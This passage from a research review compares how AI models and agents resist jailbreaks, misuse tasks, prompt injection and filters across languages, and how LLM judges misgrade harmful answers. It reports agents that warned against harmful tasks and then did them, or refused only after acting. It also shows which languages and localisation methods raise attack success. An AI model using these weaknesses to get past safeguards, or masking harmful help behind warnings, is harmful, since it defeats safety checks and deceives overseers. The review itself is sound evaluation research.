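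Specialization explains much less of the language effect in the closed models. The effect was 4.0 points with jailbreaks (measured by risk score) and 4.5 points without them (measured by compliance). The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but nothing suggests that removing the jailbreaks made the effect smaller.

If general caution is the cause, models should also refuse harmless prompts more often in Korean, and they did. The open-weight columns below apparently include the Korean models.

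| Refusal rate | Closed, harmful | Closed, harmless | Open-weight, harmful | Open-weight, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US or no setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, US or no setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

In the first two rows, the closed models refused 4.7 points more of the harmful prompts and 4.3 points more of the harmless ones in Korean than in English. They were no better at telling the two apart in Korean, and the extra refusals made them less useful to ordinary Korean users. The harmless prompts were deliberately borderline, so the models probably refuse everyday questions less often than they refused these prompts.

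Caution can't fully explain the language effect for the open-weight models, because their refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 1.3 points. Most models also gave less harmful answers in Korean when they didn't refuse. In those answers alone, the language effect was still 8.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.4 for Mistral Large 3.

A third possible explanation is weak Korean, since a model that writes a language badly may leave out the dangerous details. This may partly explain the results for some models, but it is a poor explanation for HyperCLOVA X, which comes from the Korean company Naver and gave answers that were 19.0 points less harmful in Korean. The jailbreak working less well in its Korean version is a better explanation, because a model can continue the jailbreak's story without reaching the harmful part.

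A stronger test of specialization would use jailbreaks developed in Korean from the start, and XL-SafetyBench comes close to this. For each of ten countries, Choi, Kim and colleagues generated harmful requests in the local language, had native speakers select the best, and used a language model to develop 450 jailbreaks from them. The table gives attack success rates for four models in four of the countries.

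| Model | United States | South Korea | Türkiye | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 33.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 69.3% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 30.9% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 80.0% |

All four did worse on the Korean prompts than on the American ones, as specialization would predict. However, the prompts for different countries are not translations of each other, so the Korean ones may just be better attacks. The figures therefore can't show that Korean makes these models less safe, only that it doesn't protect them from attackers who work in Korean.

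### Studies that found the opposite

Several other studies found that local settings made attacks *more* successful. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) starts from harmful English prompts, replaces the specifics with labelled slots, such as a target, an act or a method, and then fills the slots with material from Korean laws, court cases, news and online forums. The table gives attack success rates for plain requests, all in Korean.

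| Model | Direct translation | Korean names in fixed templates | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 31.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.6% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 9.3% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 11.9% | 13.9% | 23.1% |

CAGE prompts beat direct translations by about 11 points on average. Putting Korean names into templates made almost no difference on average, so the names can't account for most of the gain. CAGE prompts also contain more detail and state the harmful aim more clearly, and either difference could make an attack more successful in any country.

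Kim, Lim and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of detail by writing detailed prompts in both languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 8.6% of the detailed English prompts and 43.8% of the Korean ones. They call this 35-point difference a culture effect and attribute it to the model's poor knowledge of Korea. But the English prompts were about Western countries and the Korean ones about Korea, so language and setting changed together. Separating them would require Korean prompts about the US and English prompts about Korea, which ROK-FORTRESS includes and CAGE lacks.

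*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text. Attack success rose from 29.4% with English prompts to 38.2% with culturally adapted Korean ones, but here too both language and setting changed. For one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, adding cultural content raised the rate by only 2.7 points.

KSAFE-MM also has one part on general risks and another on specifically Korean ones, such as false claims about the country's history. Nine of the twelve models had a lower attack success rate on the Korean part. The researchers do not attribute this to culture, since the two parts differ in topics, images and wording. Still, the result makes KSAFE-MM weaker evidence against ROK-FORTRESS than its headline figure suggests.

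Lee and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the type of prompt. Many earlier multilingual tests used short, plain requests, and with plain requests the open-weight models they tested also complied more in Korean. CAGE fits this account fairly well. Its prompts also worked better than direct translations when the researchers added automated jailbreaks, but those methods search for wording that works on each prompt, so there was no finished jailbreak for translation to weaken.

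The choice of models probably matters too. CAGE used small open-weight models, mostly from 2024. When Lee and colleagues reran the older MultiJail prompts on 13 models, unsafe answers were only 2.3 points more common in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, which could be chance. But the difference was 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.4 points for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, both of which are in the CAGE table.

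A Korean setting lowered risk in ROK-FORTRESS but raised attack success in CAGE, most likely because the studies changed different things. ROK-FORTRESS kept each American scheme and swapped the names, while CAGE filled the scheme with new local material.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) supports this reading with an experiment in twelve languages. The researchers used either generic or local names in each request and kept the rest the same. The success rates were within three points of each other, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that worked with at least one kind of name worked with both. A tester who looks only at the average could therefore conclude that local versions are unnecessary and miss the failures that only they reveal.

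### How far the Korean results extend

ROK-FORTRESS covers one pair of languages and one pair of countries, and Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly. Even within that scope, the sign of the language effect depended on the model and on whether the request contained a jailbreak. There is little reason to expect the 10-point figure to hold for Thai or Arabic. Korean has plenty of training text and a domestic AI industry, which many languages lack.

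Nor do translated jailbreaks always fail in Korean, as the joint exercise by national AI institutes showed with two older open-weight models.

The best evidence on whether the setting effect extends to other languages is *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026), from the company behind CAGE. It applied the same method to Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, with 500 translated and 500 adapted prompts in each. The adapted prompts succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. The average gap was similar across the four languages, ranging from 7.9 points in Japanese to 11.8 in Thai.

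The results for particular kinds of harm were much less alike.

| Change in attack success after adaptation, in points | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | −15.5 | +7.4 | +20.3 | +5.4 |
| Illegal activities | +21.3 | −1.5 | +6.1 | −9.2 |
| Violence and extremism | +0.6 | +3.3 | +10.5 | +9.1 |
| Privacy violation | +10.7 | +10.3 | +14.5 | +10.4 |

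In Korean, adaptation mattered a great deal for illegal activities and hardly at all for violent extremism, but the reverse was true in Khmer. A tester who relied only on the Korean results would therefore have been wrong about Khmer.

Some of these gains may also come from fixing bad prompts. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how well a prompt targets the intended harm, the translated Japanese prompts for toxic language scored 0.56 and the adapted ones 4.25. Many of the translations barely called for toxic language, so the 14-point rise in attack success for that category is weak evidence about the effect of Japanese culture. All four models were small and open-weight, and nobody has tested every combination of language and setting on frontier models for a second pair of countries.

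## Harmful tasks given to agents in different languages

A refusal test usually ends when the model answers. An agent that accepts a harmful request still has to carry it out, often through many tool calls, and it can fail at any of them. Its refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how much harm it would do when given requests in a particular language.

An agent's words can also differ from its actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working in Korean that warned against a task and then did it anyway. Others refused in their final reply after they had already started the harmful action, and a grader who read only that reply would count the run as safe. In one Farsi task, however, an agent began to prepare a phishing email, recognized what it was and sent the user a warning instead.

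### Attack success in seven languages

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu on 44 harmful scenarios from AgentHarm, an English benchmark of agent misuse. Each scenario has four versions, which differ in how detailed the request is and whether it names the tools to use, for a total of 176 prompts in each language. The agents ran on Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from the second half of 2025.

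Another language model played the user. It pursued each task over several messages and could start again up to ten times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent completed every stage of the task. The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
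| Chinese | 85.2% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| French | 89.2% | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Ukrainian | 84.7% | 50.6% | 65.9% |
| Hindi | 83.0% | 52.8% | 65.3% |
| Urdu | 88.6% | 46.6% | 68.8% |
| Telugu | 80.1% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| Success in at least one language | 98.9% | 77.3% | 81.8% |

The attack success rate doesn't rise steadily as a language's training text gets scarcer. Urdu and Telugu have the least text of the seven languages, yet Telugu had the lowest rate for Qwen3-Next and a middling one for the other two models. Talokar and colleagues stress this result because it differs from the early findings on chatbots. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini, however, English had the lowest rate, so an English-only test of those two models would have understated attack success in every other language, by up to 9 points.

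The bottom row shows the success rate when a prompt counts as successful if the attack worked in any of the seven languages. For GPT-5.1, this raises the rate from 44% in English to 77%. A user who can switch languages clearly has a better chance, but also gets up to seventy attempts instead of ten. Measuring how much the switching itself adds would require a comparison with seventy attempts in English.

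### The hazard ratio

An attack success rate leaves out how many attempts the user needed. Talokar and colleagues therefore also estimated the hazard, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds given that all earlier attempts at the same task have failed. Their model is

*h*(*s*) = *h*₀(*s*) × e^*β*

where *s* is the number of the attempt, *h*₀(*s*) is the hazard for that task in English, and e^*β* is the hazard ratio, the factor by which another language multiplies the English hazard. Every task has its own *h*₀, so the model never compares an easy task in Hindi with a hard one in English.

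Suppose each attempt in English has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A hazard ratio of 1.5 raises the chance per attempt to 15% and the chance of at least one success to 80%. A ratio of 0.5 lowers them to 5% and 40%.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the hazard ratios. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference from English. An asterisk marks each interval that excludes 1.

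| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64* |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79* |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98* | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08* |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74* | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, and chance alone would produce about one such interval. Language therefore seems to matter for some models, but the direction varies. Gemini was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. A shortage of training text can't explain the French result, because French has plenty.

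Many of the other intervals are too wide to rule out much. For GPT-5.1 in Hindi, the data are compatible both with no real difference from English and with a hazard nearly twice as high. The 176 prompts are also versions of only 44 scenarios, so they contain less information than 176 separate scenarios would.

Qwen3-Next completed fewer harmful tasks in Telugu than in English, but this seems to reflect a lack of skill rather than caution. AgentHarm also gives a partial score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent used the right tools, in the right order, with suitable inputs. By this measure, Qwen3-Next did slightly more of the harmful work in Telugu (74.1) than in English (72.6). The researchers read the conversations and found that the agent called the tools but often didn't get results that served the user's purpose. A model that used tools better in Telugu would probably complete more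 of the harmful tasks.

Persistence affected scores far more than language did. In English, Qwen3-Next's partial score was 35.1 when it received a single harmful request and 72.7 in the best of up to ten conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested only in English, went from 16.0 to 32.3. Some of this increase comes from taking the best of several attempts, but a determined user would also try several times.

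Two changes to the set-up had smaller effects. Writing the simulated user's plans in French, Hindi or Telugu instead of English changed the partial scores by at most 2.2 points. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1's partial score was 34.1 in English and 40.5 in Telugu. At a medium reasoning setting, the scores were 30.3 and 32.9. The gap was narrower, but each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the narrowing could be chance.

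### Similar skill on harmless tasks

Agents might be more willing to do harm in low-resource languages but worse at it, which could leave attack success rates similar across languages. To check for this, Talokar and colleagues also ran AgentHarm's harmless tasks, which need similar tool use. The table gives partial scores.

| Model | English | Average of six other languages | Range of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
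| Qwen3-Next | 79.2 | 76.0 | 74.0–79.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 69.6–77.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 73.8 | 72.9–74.9 |

The researchers conclude that the agents were about equally capable in all seven languages. The agents were probably slightly better in English, since all 18 scores in other languages were below the English ones. For every model, though, the three lowest scores were in Chinese, French and Ukrainian, so the agents were no worse in the languages with the least training text. Weak skill in Urdu or Telugu is therefore unlikely to be hiding a much greater willingness to do harm. The check is incomplete because it used single requests, while the harmful tasks ran over long conversations, where Qwen3-Next had trouble with Telugu.

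A gap of 2 or 3 points is much smaller than the gaps in other agent tests. In OmnilingualGAIA2, the average gap ranged from 9 to 18 points depending on the model, and on the research tasks in MAPS it was about 12 points. The most likely reason is that those tests have longer and harder tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 97% in another language, it completes a three-step task 97% of the time in English and 91% in the other language. For a twenty-step task, the figures are 82% and 54%.

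The scoring also differs. OmnilingualGAIA2 fails a whole run for one missing action, while AgentHarm gives partial credit, so a single mistake lowers the score less. The translated AgentHarm prompts also keep file paths, web addresses and account names in English, which avoids some of the mismatches that broke tasks in other tests. Each score in the table has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the true gap could be several points larger than it appears.

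These results apply best to short misuse tasks. They provide little evidence about operations that take an agent hundreds of steps, where small differences in reliability add up.

### Fraud and data leakage in nine languages

The national AI institutes found a clearer disadvantage outside English. After their exercise on chat models, they tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in work led by Singapore. The agents ran on two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Each received 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, and human annotators judged the runs.

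What counted as a pass depended on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Number | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | The agent refuses outright |
| The user's request is harmless, but material the agent reads contains an injection | 38 | The injection fails, and the agent doesn't refuse the user's request |
| The request is harmless but vague or risky | 25 | The agent completes it safely or asks for clarification |

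An overall pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, because an agent that can't operate the calendar fails harmless tasks that need it. The French evaluators considered this rate extremely difficult to interpret. The refusal rate for harmful requests is easier to interpret and more relevant to threat actors. The table gives both rates, with some figures calculated from the results Seah and colleagues list for each kind of task.

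| Language | Model A, all tasks passed | Model B, all tasks passed | Model A, harmful requests refused | Model B, harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% | 49% | 33% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% | 44% | 27% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 43% | Not given |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 33% | 13% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 41% | 31% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | Not given | Not given |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | Not given | Not given |
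| Mandarin | 39% | 27% | 31% | 26% |
| Telugu | About 33% | About 14% | 22% | 19% |

Model B's overall pass rates show no consistent pattern across languages, but refusals are more consistent. In all five languages with figures for both models, each model refused fewer harmful requests than in English. Model A refused about half of them in English and about a fifth in Telugu. French was an exception for Model B, which did better there than in English, both overall and on all three kinds of task.

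In one fraud task, the user asked the agent to pose as a phone company and get a customer to reset a payment PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. The French evaluators looked for kinds of request that an agent refused in only one language, but found no clear pattern because a slight change of wording could reverse the result.

The Korean evaluators also compared each run with the English run of the same task. Both runs passed in 62 cases, both failed in 118, only the English run passed in 50, and only the Korean run passed in 9. The McNemar test gives (50 − 9)² / 59 = 28.5, far above the threshold of 3.84, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Part of it may come from how the agents interact with users rather than from safety training, because they stopped to ask for confirmation more often in English and tended to start on the task directly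 in Korean.

The two studies, which seem to disagree, measured different things. The institutes counted a harmful task as failed even if the agent carried out only part of it, whereas Talokar and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent finished. Model A partly carried out harmful activity in 36% of fraud tasks in Telugu and 14% in English, and Model B did so in 22% and 6%. Many of the extra failures in Telugu were therefore attempts that the agent didn't complete.

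The Farsi evaluators also found that agents that began a harmful task tended to finish it in English but only get partway in Farsi, because their tool calls failed. The evaluators expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. This reasoning holds as long as safety training in Farsi doesn't improve at the same pace.

The test itself caused some of those failed tool calls. The institutes had to translate parts of the tools as well as the requests, and the two didn't always match. In Telugu and Hindi, some agents converted a name back into English letters and then couldn't find it. With better tools, the test might have recorded more completed harmful tasks in these languages.

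The results also come from a single run in each language, and 2 percentage points amount to about three tasks. The tools were simulated, and a few agents noticed. One created a fake identity as requested but cautioned that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. The set-up had few safeguards around the models, so the pass rates reflect the models' own behavior more than that of any product built on them.

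### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user and may write in a different language. A Korean user's agent might read a web page with hidden instructions in English. The attack works only if the agent can understand and follow those instructions, so weak language skills may protect the user. A low attack success rate in a language could mean either that the agent recognized the attack or that it couldn't carry it out.

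The pass rates below are for tasks with injections in the institutes' exercise. The Kiswahili and Mandarin figures combine separate results for fraud and leakage.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 8% |
| Kiswahili | 79% | 32% |
| Hindi | 61% | 11% |
| Japanese | 58% | 13% |
| Telugu | 53% | 5% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 16% |

Both models did better in Kiswahili than in English, although they had refused fewer harmful requests in Kiswahili. Model A did much worse in Mandarin. Each of the 38 tasks is worth 2.6 points, so only the largest of these differences are meaningful. Both models also did better in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless. The evaluators attribute this to the models' difficulty following injected Farsi instructions rather than to greater caution. In Korean, neither model successfully refused any of the injected tasks. Agents in several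 languages sometimes copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without acting on it, which counts as a pass but is weak evidence of how they would treat a more realistic one.

MAPS has a larger sample of 400 security tasks from Agent Security Benchmark. They cover prompt injections, false entries in an agent's memory and misuse of tools. Hofman and colleagues ran them on GPT-5-mini and on Qwen2 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The middle column gives GPT-5-mini's results when software first translated the prompts into English.

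| Language | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, translated into English | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7% | – | 48.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 35.7% | 57.6% |
| Italian | 39.2% | 35.5% | 59.2% |
| Russian | 39.5% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| German | 40.0% | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Hebrew | 40.5% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 42.5% | 51.6% |
| Korean | 53.0% | 44.2% | 57.0% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 48.0% | 63.3% |
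| Japanese | 56.0% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Portuguese | 57.0% | 30.5% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 58.7% | 35.5% | 44.7% |

For GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded more often in every other language than in English, averaging 47.3% against 32.7%, so an English-only test would have missed nearly a third of the average risk. A shortage of training text doesn't explain which languages did worst, since the highest rates were in Chinese and Portuguese, which both have plenty of it. The rate in Portuguese was also 18 points higher than in Spanish, a closely related language, which suggests that something in the Portuguese prompts mattered more than the language itself.

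Translation into English brought the Chinese and Portuguese rates down to about the English level and lowered the overall average to 40.4%. It didn't lower the rate in Arabic, and it raised the rate in Hebrew. The method is cheap enough for a product to use, but these results don't guarantee that it would work in any particular language.

Apart from English, attacks on Qwen2 7B succeeded least often in Chinese and Japanese, two of the languages in which GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable. Qwen2's attack success rate was 3.5 points lower in Chinese than in English, and about the same in Japanese as in English. Hofman and colleagues attribute these low rates to Qwen2's strong training in Chinese and Japanese. The difference between Chinese and English is small enough to be chance, but the average difference of nearly 14 points between Chinese and the other ten languages is too large for that. The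 languages a developer chooses for training can therefore matter more than whether the user writes in English.

Performance on ordinary tasks poorly predicted how often attacks succeeded in each language. With GPT-5-mini, the research agent in MAPS did better in Japanese than in any other language except English, yet 56% of attacks succeeded in Japanese. Spanish was among the worst languages for research tasks but tied for the lowest attack success rate outside English.

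The paper gives contradictory descriptions of the hostile text in these tasks, saying in one place that it was left unchanged and in another that it was directly translated. If the hostile text stayed in English, the figures measure what happens when a user and an attacker write in different languages. That situation is realistic, but it differs from one in which both write in the same language.

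The institutes' earlier exercise compared Korean with English, and the difference was in the same direction as in GPT-5-mini's results. Vij and colleagues found 127 cases in which an injection worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. The McNemar test statistic is 37.5, so chance is again a very unlikely explanation. But these were chat models that received the developer's instructions and the attack together in one message. An agent that finds hidden text in a file may behave differently.

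There is little evidence on languages with less text. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), hidden injections succeeded in 5 of 16 English runs, 1 of 16 Tamil runs and 5 of 15 runs in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. The low Tamil figure is consistent with agents following injections less well in languages they are weaker in, but with so few runs it could easily be due to chance.

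### Filters outside the model

Many products rely on both the model's own refusals and filters, which are separate classifiers that screen requests and answers. A filter is trained on its own data, so it has its own strengths and weaknesses in each language.

Talokar and colleagues added two filters to the Qwen3-Next agent, one at a time. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 screens for attempts to get around a model's safety training, and OpenAI's moderation service screens for harmful content. For comparison, they tried a safety instruction, a few sentences telling the model to refuse if a conversation reveals a harmful plan. The table shows how much each measure lowered the partial score on harmful tasks, as a percentage of the score without it.

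| Language | Prompt Guard 2 | OpenAI moderation | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% |
| Chinese | 2.4% | 12.0% | 38.2% |
| French | 0.3% | 17.2% | 34.8% |
| Ukrainian | 0.4% | 10.8% | 33.3% |
| Hindi | 0.8% | 7.7% | 40.5% |
| Urdu | 0.1% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Telugu | 0% | 2.4% | 36.7% |

Prompt Guard had little effect in English and almost none in the other languages. OpenAI's service had a moderate effect that weakened in the languages with less text, and its effect in Telugu was a fifth of that in English. The safety instruction worked about equally well in all seven languages, probably because it relies on the model's own understanding of the conversation. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, it worked better in Telugu than in English. However, it lowered Qwen3-Next's score on harmless tasks by almost 6%, while the filters hardly affected performance on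 those tasks.

A filter can also do well on harmful requests by blocking nearly everything. Talokar and colleagues left out Llama Guard, another of Meta's filters, because it had rejected 47.2% of the harmless tasks in a first trial. In the institutes' exercise, the Canadian evaluators ran the fraud and leakage prompts through Granite Guardian, a small filter with 2 billion parameters. It flagged 96.5% to 100% of them in Farsi and Telugu, far more than the agents themselves refused. This result is hard to assess because Seah and colleagues don't report how often the filter flagged harmless prompts. They also give no figures for English.

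Other studies of filters suggest that false alarms are a particular problem in comparisons between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the developers of a multilingual filter, describes how filters can learn the shortcut of rating a text as more dangerous just because it is in a non-Latin script. Such a filter would catch many harmful requests in Hindi or Thai but also block many harmless ones. The paper also warns that a filter that scores well in English may do much worse in languages its training didn't cover.

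*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) studied hate-speech filters in eleven languages. Depending on the language, one filter wrongly flagged between 39% and 62% of harmless comparison texts and missed between 19% and 54% of hateful ones. It tended to miss less in the languages where it raised more false alarms, so apparent differences in protection were partly differences in how readily the filter flagged any text.

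A filter that flags very little will also raise few false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that it works well. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that Google's ShieldGemma flagged 6% of prompts asking for misinformation in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. *BabelSafe* (2026), a comparison of 11 multilingual filters, avoids giving credit to such filters by highlighting low false-alarm rates only among those that catch at least half of the unsafe material.

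Developers can't easily train a safety filter on every language. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter trained on 13 languages, chosen to represent groups of similar languages, and intended to cover 100. Its protection in the other 87 depends on how well the training carries over, so it needs to be tested in each one.

### Testing the model and the product separately

Filters can widen the gap between languages. With up to five attempts per task, Qwen3-Next's partial score on harmful tasks was 67.9 in English and 71.1 in Telugu, a difference of about 3 points. Applying the reductions in the table for OpenAI's moderation service gives about 59 in English and 69 in Telugu, a difference of about 10 points that comes mostly from the filter. A developer would miss this larger gap if they tested only the model in both languages, or tested the full product only in English.

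If testers test only the product and a filter blocks a Farsi request, they don't learn whether the model would have refused it. This matters if someone uses the model without the filter, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can, or if the developer replaces the filter with one that doesn't cover Farsi.

A full comparison would therefore require running the same harmful and harmless tasks in each language, with the filter on and off, and recording what the filter blocked, what the agent refused, and what it attempted and completed. Talokar and colleagues came closest, but they used fairly simple tasks and tested most of the languages with only one model.

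## Errors introduced by graders

Many of the results so far depend on an LLM judge. If the judge misses more harmful answers in Thai than in English, a model will look safer in Thai even if it behaves the same way in both languages. Grading errors can also hide a real difference between languages or make it appear reversed.

### How a grader creates a false difference

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful by mistake. Together they determine the rate a tester observes:

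observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and another language. The judge has a false-positive rate of 2% in both, but its sensitivity is 95% in English and 75% in the other language. The table shows the result for 1,000 requests in each language.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
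| Harmful answers | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 190 | 150 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags | 16 | 16 |
| **Observed rate** | **20.6%** | **16.6%** |

The true difference is zero, but the measured rate of harmful answers is 4 points lower in the other language. Lower sensitivity has a larger effect when harmful answers are more common, so the same judge would create a 12-point difference if the true rate were 60%.

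A grader's false positives distort the measured rate of harmful answers more when such answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful in each of two languages, and the grader catches 95% of them in both. If it also wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in the first language and 5% in the second, the measured rates will be 2.9% and 5.9%, and the model will seem to give harmful answers about twice as often in the second language.

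The formula also applies to capability evaluations, with correct solutions in place of harmful answers. If a judge rejects correct work more often in Turkish than in English, the agent looks less capable in Turkish.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a tester knows the judge's two error rates in a language, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

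For the other language in the example, this is (16.6 − 2) / (75 − 2) = 20%. The tester estimates the judge's error rates by having people grade a random sample of answers in each language, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and comparing their labels with the judge's.

The sample has to be fairly large. Of 200 answers, only about 40 would be harmful, so an estimated sensitivity of 75% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The corrected rate could then range from 17% to 24%, which is too wide to rule out the 4-point difference the correction was meant to check.

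Sampling by verdict can be more efficient when harm is rare. People might check 100 answers that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed. In the example, they would find about 90 harmful answers in the first group and 6 in the second. The estimated share of harmful answers is then 16.6% × 0.90 + 83.4% × 0.06, again about 20%.

People don't always apply the same standard in every language, though both methods assume they do. In the national AI institutes' exercise on chat models, Vij and colleagues describe two similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The French annotator considered the details usable instructions, but the English annotator didn't. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other, and some changed their verdicts on a second reading. Having the same bilingual people grade both languages would reduce this problem.

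### Judges and people on chat answers

The Japanese results from that exercise show how much harm a judge can miss. Annotators and the judge both graded 400 Japanese answers from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable answers flagged by the judge | 0 | 0 |
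| **Unacceptable rate according to the judge** | **10.3%** | **2.8%** |

The judge ranked the two models correctly but missed about half of the unacceptable answers from Model 1 and nearly two-thirds of those from Model 2. Its sensitivity may differ between models, but with only 30 unacceptable answers from Model 2, the difference could be chance. Correcting Model 2's rate with the sensitivity measured on Model 1 would give 5.4% instead of 7.5%, so labeling a sample from every model is safer.

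The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree and may partly explain the absence of false alarms.

Across the ten languages, the judge and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), followed by Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer. These figures seem to include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and disagreed mostly about refusals.

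The judge was usually too lenient. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one Telugu case, a model explained step by step how to run an advertising campaign with a faked video of a brand's spokesperson. The judge accepted the answer because it ended with a short section on ethics. Both models had refused the same request in English.

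Most of the 21 answers that people found unacceptable only in Farsi were generally safe but contained a harmful detail, such as advice to send secret defence information through a messaging app. The judge overlooked these details and accepted the answers, so an automated comparison would have missed most of the real difference between the languages.

Indirect refusals were hard to recognize. Of the 400 Japanese answers from Model 1, people counted 38% as refusals and the judge counted only 17%. In Farsi, the judge often missed even explicit refusals unless they came at the start. In Kiswahili, it counted more refusals than people did. An automatic refusal rate could therefore be too low in one language and too high in another.

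Graders made some errors by applying a grading question too literally. For many jailbreaking prompts, the grader had to decide whether the answer revealed a particular word. In one case from the Korean comparison, the evaluation did not count "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r". Vij and colleagues found 19 cases in which differences in grading made an attack count as successful in Korean but not in English.

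Answering in French, a model declined to give a password but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge counted the secret as safe. A grading question should therefore specify which spellings and indirect disclosures count as revealing a secret.

### Judges and people on agent runs

Agents are harder to grade because the judge has to read the whole run as well as the final reply. In the institutes' later exercise on fraud and data leakage, Seah and colleagues used two judges, a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one that officially supports only English. The large judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the small one in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

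The chapters on individual languages give more detail.

| Language | Large judge, fraud | Small judge, fraud | Large judge, leakage | Small judge, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

The Mandarin figures and some of the Hindi figures are too high to fit the overall ranges, probably because the teams counted differently. The Mandarin team attributes some of its disagreements to runs that people had marked as impossible to assess. The French and Korean figures are close to the English ones, so judges don't necessarily do worse outside English.

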